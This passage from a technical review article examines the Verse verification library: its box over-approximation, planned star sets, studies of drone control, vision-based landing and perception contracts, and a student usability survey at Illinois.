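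The gearbox result is by far the worst. Li and colleagues attribute it to the gearbox's frequent impacts, which each trigger a reset. At every mode change, Verse fits a new box around the states that satisfy the guard, and each new box adds some states the system can't reach. CORA and JuliaReach use shapes that can represent how variables depend on one another, so they lose less precision.

The sensor-reading test from the previous section shows how much this repeated boxing enlarges the computed sets and slows the analysis. Its controller reads a sensor 100 times a second, and the analysis covers one second. When the simulator handled the readings internally, the final set was 1.21 times the size of the starting set. When each reading counted as a mode change, the ratio was 105, and the analysis took 10.3 s instead of 0.65 s.

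Li and colleagues plan to replace boxes with generalised star sets. A star set describes its states as a centre plus a combination of fixed directions, with limits on how much of each direction to add. Several variables can share a direction, so the set can represent how they vary together. For the car at 1.5 seconds, a star set would preserve the relation that the car's position is its starting point plus 1.5 times its speed. This would rule out the impossible combination of a position of 16 m and a speed of 9 m/s.

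In preliminary work on a version called "Starred Verse", star sets reduced the diameter of reachable sets by up to 50% in scenarios with many variables. That would help where boxes are only slightly too large to prove safety within the margin. But for the gearbox, halving Verse's ratio would still leave it more than 50 times CORA's.

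## Verse in research and in the classroom

Most published studies that use Verse are about drones and other small aircraft. The most detailed one tests a controller that adjusts itself when the drone doesn't behave as expected.

### Drones with an unknown mass

Suppose a quadrotor's controller is designed for a mass of 1 kg, but a parcel brings the drone's mass to 1.2 kg. The controller supplies enough thrust to hold up 1 kg, which is about 2 N too little, so the drone sinks. An ordinary controller then adds thrust in proportion to the height error. If it adds 10 N per metre, the drone settles about 20 cm too low.

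L1 adaptive control is designed to correct this kind of error. One part of the controller predicts how the drone would move if the assumed mass were right. Another part compares the prediction with the actual motion to estimate the missing force, here about 2 N. A filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimate before the controller adds it to the thrust.

Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library*, analysed a simulated quadrotor with 18 state variables: three each for position, velocity and rate of rotation, and nine for orientation. The quadrotor's mass changed rapidly within known limits, but the controller had only a fixed, wrong value for it. The researchers made the mass an extra state variable so that the reachable set would cover every permitted starting mass. The quadrotor's possible heights followed the intended path more closely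 with L1 control than without it.

Song and colleagues also delayed the controller's commands. A drone flying at 2 m/s covers 12 cm in 60 ms, so a late correction responds to a position the drone has already left. They found "reasonably good performance" with delays of up to 60 ms and a gradual decline beyond that. March 2023 slides by Li, Song and colleagues for the NASA-sponsored AVIATE centre, *Code-Level Verification for Autonomy (TC2)*, show results for six delays between 20 and 150 ms.

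The study set no numerical requirement, such as staying within 30 cm of the path, so the 60 ms figure is a judgement based on plots, not a limit that Verse certified. The study also used a single drone that never changed mode. Verse therefore did little more than run DryVR, and the study provides almost no evidence about the layer that handles several vehicles and their decisions. The slides list switching between models or controllers as future work.

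A follow-up by Song, Cheng and colleagues (2024), *Verification of Design Specifications in L1 Adaptive Control*, compares this approach with the controller's own theory. The theory bounds how far the drone can stray, but these bounds can be very loose because they have to hold in general. Verse analyses one particular design, which can give tighter and more realistic bounds. However, DryVR's bounds hold only with high probability, so they are less certain than the theory's.

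### Neural networks as controllers

Verse can also analyse a drone flown by a neural network, because the network can run inside the simulator. Verse needs only the resulting trajectories, not the network's weights. The drones in the library's main examples work this way, and so does the one in the beginners' tutorial.

This can reduce precision if the controller chooses among a few fixed commands. Two drones in almost the same state may fall on opposite sides of a threshold and receive different commands, and the learned bound has to allow for the difference. Li and colleagues measured this effect in the much simpler system from their sensor-reading test. Rounding the controller's output to steps of 0.05 increased the final set from 1.21 to 3.46 times the size of the starting set.

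The AVIATE slides name two further projects. One, by Puthumanaillam, Ornik and others, applies Verse to control by deep neural networks. The other, which the slides describe as ongoing, is by Peng Wei at George Washington University and concerns air-traffic management with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The slides give no results for either project. They do report that Verse found two drones on stacked tracks might come too close to each other, and that changing parameters in the decision logic mitigated the problem.

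### Landing with a camera

The most ambitious application is an automated landing system for air taxis. In *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Bansal, Wang and colleagues used a simulated MiniHawk, a small aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. One simulator computed the aircraft's motion and another rendered photorealistic camera images of a city. The landing system found the pad in these images, planned a path and sent waypoints to a standard flight controller.

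Verse treated this entire chain as a black box. A landing counted as safe if the reachable set touched no obstacle during the flight and lay entirely inside the landing area at the end.

A coauthor's project page, *VTOL Landing Verification*, describes five scenarios:

1. The aircraft knows exactly where to land, and its starting point varies.
2. It has only an approximate target, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the helipad.
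3. A larger aircraft intrudes into its path.
4. It has no target and must find the helipad with its camera.
5. It must find the helipad while another aircraft is in the way.

None of the computed sets overlapped an obstacle. The page concludes that the MiniHawk is "suitable for real-world autonomous VTOL applications", which is far too strong. Each set came from only 10 simulated flights. If each flight counts as one independent sample, DryVR's sampling formula gives 95% confidence only that the learned bound holds for more than 70% of cases. DryVR's bounds did much better in its developers' own tests, but those tests didn't involve a camera and a simulated city. In the second scenario, the error in the approximate target also follows a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so no finite box can cover every approximate target.

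The landing study had coauthors at the University of Nevada, Reno and Tennessee Technological University, so researchers outside Illinois have worked with Verse. But Mitra coauthored that study, both L1 studies and all three papers on Verse's publication list. In *Automated Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Melatti says that students on his 2023/24 master's course at the University of L'Aquila in Italy could base an exam on a research paper. His website hosts a copy of Li and colleagues' 2023 paper. This suggests that students could read about Verse there, but it doesn't show that anyone used it.

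### Cameras and the sensor model

The landing study put the camera inside the simulator, so it didn't need Verse's sensor model to represent the camera's errors. The sensor model matters when vehicles use cameras to observe one another and decide what to do.

In the published example with noisy sensors, the error in another car's position is at most 0.5 m, whatever the distance or the weather. With a camera, the error grows with distance. Suppose the software estimates distance from a car's width in the image, which is 180 pixels at 10 m and 30 pixels at 60 m. If it measures the width as one pixel too small, its estimate is wrong by about 6 cm at 10 m and about 2 m at 60 m.

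A limit of 0.5 m would be too small for the distant car, so a "safe" verdict based on it might be wrong. A limit of 2 m would cover both cars but greatly overstate the near car's error. The car from the highway example, which changes lane at a gap of 6 to 8 m, could then change lane at any gap from 4 to 10 m, and Verse would probably raise more false alarms. A neural network can also miss a car completely in fog or low sun, and an interval around the car's true position can't represent this kind of error.

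Verse's formal definition of a sensor is more flexible than this example. A sensor receives the full state of every agent, so its error can grow with distance. A user could add the light level as a state variable, as Song and colleagues did with the drone's mass. Finding a trustworthy formula for the error is harder. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the current model doesn't fully capture the state-dependent errors of machine-learned perception and doesn't account for lighting or weather.

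Li and colleagues plan to address this with perception contracts, which state how accurate a neural network's estimates must be for the whole system to behave well. Mitra's group has worked on the idea since at least 2023, when he published a paper on it with Angello Astorga, Chiao Hsieh and P. Madhusudan, according to Illinois ECE. Li and colleagues intend to use the version from *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, a 2025 paper by Li, Chenxi Ji and others.

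In a simplified example, a car is 1 m to the right of its lane's centre, and every second it moves left by half the offset its camera reports. If the camera reports 0.6 m, the car ends up 0.7 m from the centre. If it reports 1.4 m, the car ends up 0.3 m away. Both reports are wrong by 0.4 m, but the car still gets closer. If the camera reports that the car is 0.3 m to the left of the centre, an error of 1.3 m, the car steers right and ends up 1.15 m away.

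In general, this car gets closer to the centre whenever the error is smaller than its true offset. That condition can serve as the contract. A quantity that keeps shrinking, such as the offset here, is the basis of a standard stability proof named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. (Very close to the centre, no real camera could meet the condition, so a practical contract would only require the car to stay within a narrow band.)

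Engineers can then check in which conditions the network meets the contract. If its error at a 1 m offset is at most 0.4 m in daylight but reaches 1.3 m at dusk, the car's operating design domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work) includes daylight but not dusk. According to Li and colleagues, the method can identify such domains automatically.

Even with a perception contract, someone still has to establish the network's error at dusk, probably from a sample of images. Verse also doesn't include perception contracts yet. Li and colleagues' article, last revised in November 2026, lists integrating them as future work.

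### Teaching with Verse

Over 200 engineering students had used Verse by July 2024, according to *On multi-agent hybrid system verification* (Braught, 2024), a master's thesis that Mitra supervised.

The main course is ECE 484, Principles of Safe Autonomy, in which Illinois students program parts of a self-driving system and run their code on a real car. The University of Illinois' *Principles of Safe Autonomy* (2026) lists safety verification, path planning and lane detection among the topics for autumn 2026. Four of Verse's developers besides Mitra have contributed material to the course.

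Students begin learning verification in the first group assignment. In autumn 2023, this was "Reachability, Safety, Invariants and Design", and students had two weeks to complete it, according to the University of Illinois' *Assignments* (2023). An invariant is a condition that stays true however the system runs, for example that two cars are at least a metre apart. The spring 2026 course opened with a similar assignment.

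Students probably do this work in Verse. The Reliable Autonomy Research Group's *Verse Library* notes that the library is installed on most of the Ubuntu computers in lab 5072, and the University of Illinois' *Policies* (2025) gives the same room for the course's lab sessions. The autumn 2025 introductory slides for Mitra's more theoretical course on verification also list Verse among the course's tools, along with theorem provers and CROWN, a program for verifying neural networks.

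### The student survey

Braught designed an assignment in which undergraduates in a safe autonomy course used Verse to validate a design, and then surveyed them about the experience. They gave verification an average score of 54 and simulation 61 on what she calls the Software Usability Scale.

This is presumably the widely used questionnaire from Brooke (1996), *System Usability Scale (SUS)*. People rate ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use" and "I found the system very cumbersome to use", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each answer earns 0 to 4 points, with more points for agreeing with praise or disagreeing with criticism. Multiplying the total by 2.5 gives a score out of 100.

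A student who answers 3 to every statement earns 2 points for each, which gives a score of 50. Verse averaged 2.16 points per statement for verification and 2.44 for simulation, so the students were almost neutral about verification and slightly positive about simulation. Usability researchers often treat about 68 as an average score, and both results are below that. Braught concludes that Verse is usable but needs improvement, which seems a little generous given the score of 54 for verification.

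Students can use the same scenario for both tasks, calling `simulate` for one and `verify` for the other. If the gap between the scores isn't just noise, its cause is therefore probably something other than the work of writing the model. It could be longer waits or results that are harder to interpret, and a friendlier modelling language wouldn't fix either problem.

The survey can't show whether Verse is easier to use than other verification tools. Braught's abstract describes no comparison with another tool, so there is no way to know how the same students would have rated SpaceEx. The students also attended the university that develops Verse, where they could get help from people who knew it well, and they used it for an assignment instead of choosing it for their own project. A better test would randomly assign students to Verse or a rival tool, give both groups the same design problem,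 and compare how long they took and how many made mistakes.

The survey is more useful for showing what needs fixing. The students complained most often about speed and documentation. Braught responded to the complaints about speed by testing star sets, and her experiments suggested that they could make Verse faster. Two years later, star sets were still listed as a planned improvement.

She also updated the documentation, but it still contains mistakes that would confuse a beginner. In the tutorial *A First Look at Verse*, a drone has to climb over an obstacle 20 m ahead. The drone has two modes, `Cruise` and `Up`, but the decision logic checks for a mode called `Normal`, which doesn't exist. Even if the name were corrected, the drone would start climbing only after it had passed the 20 m mark.
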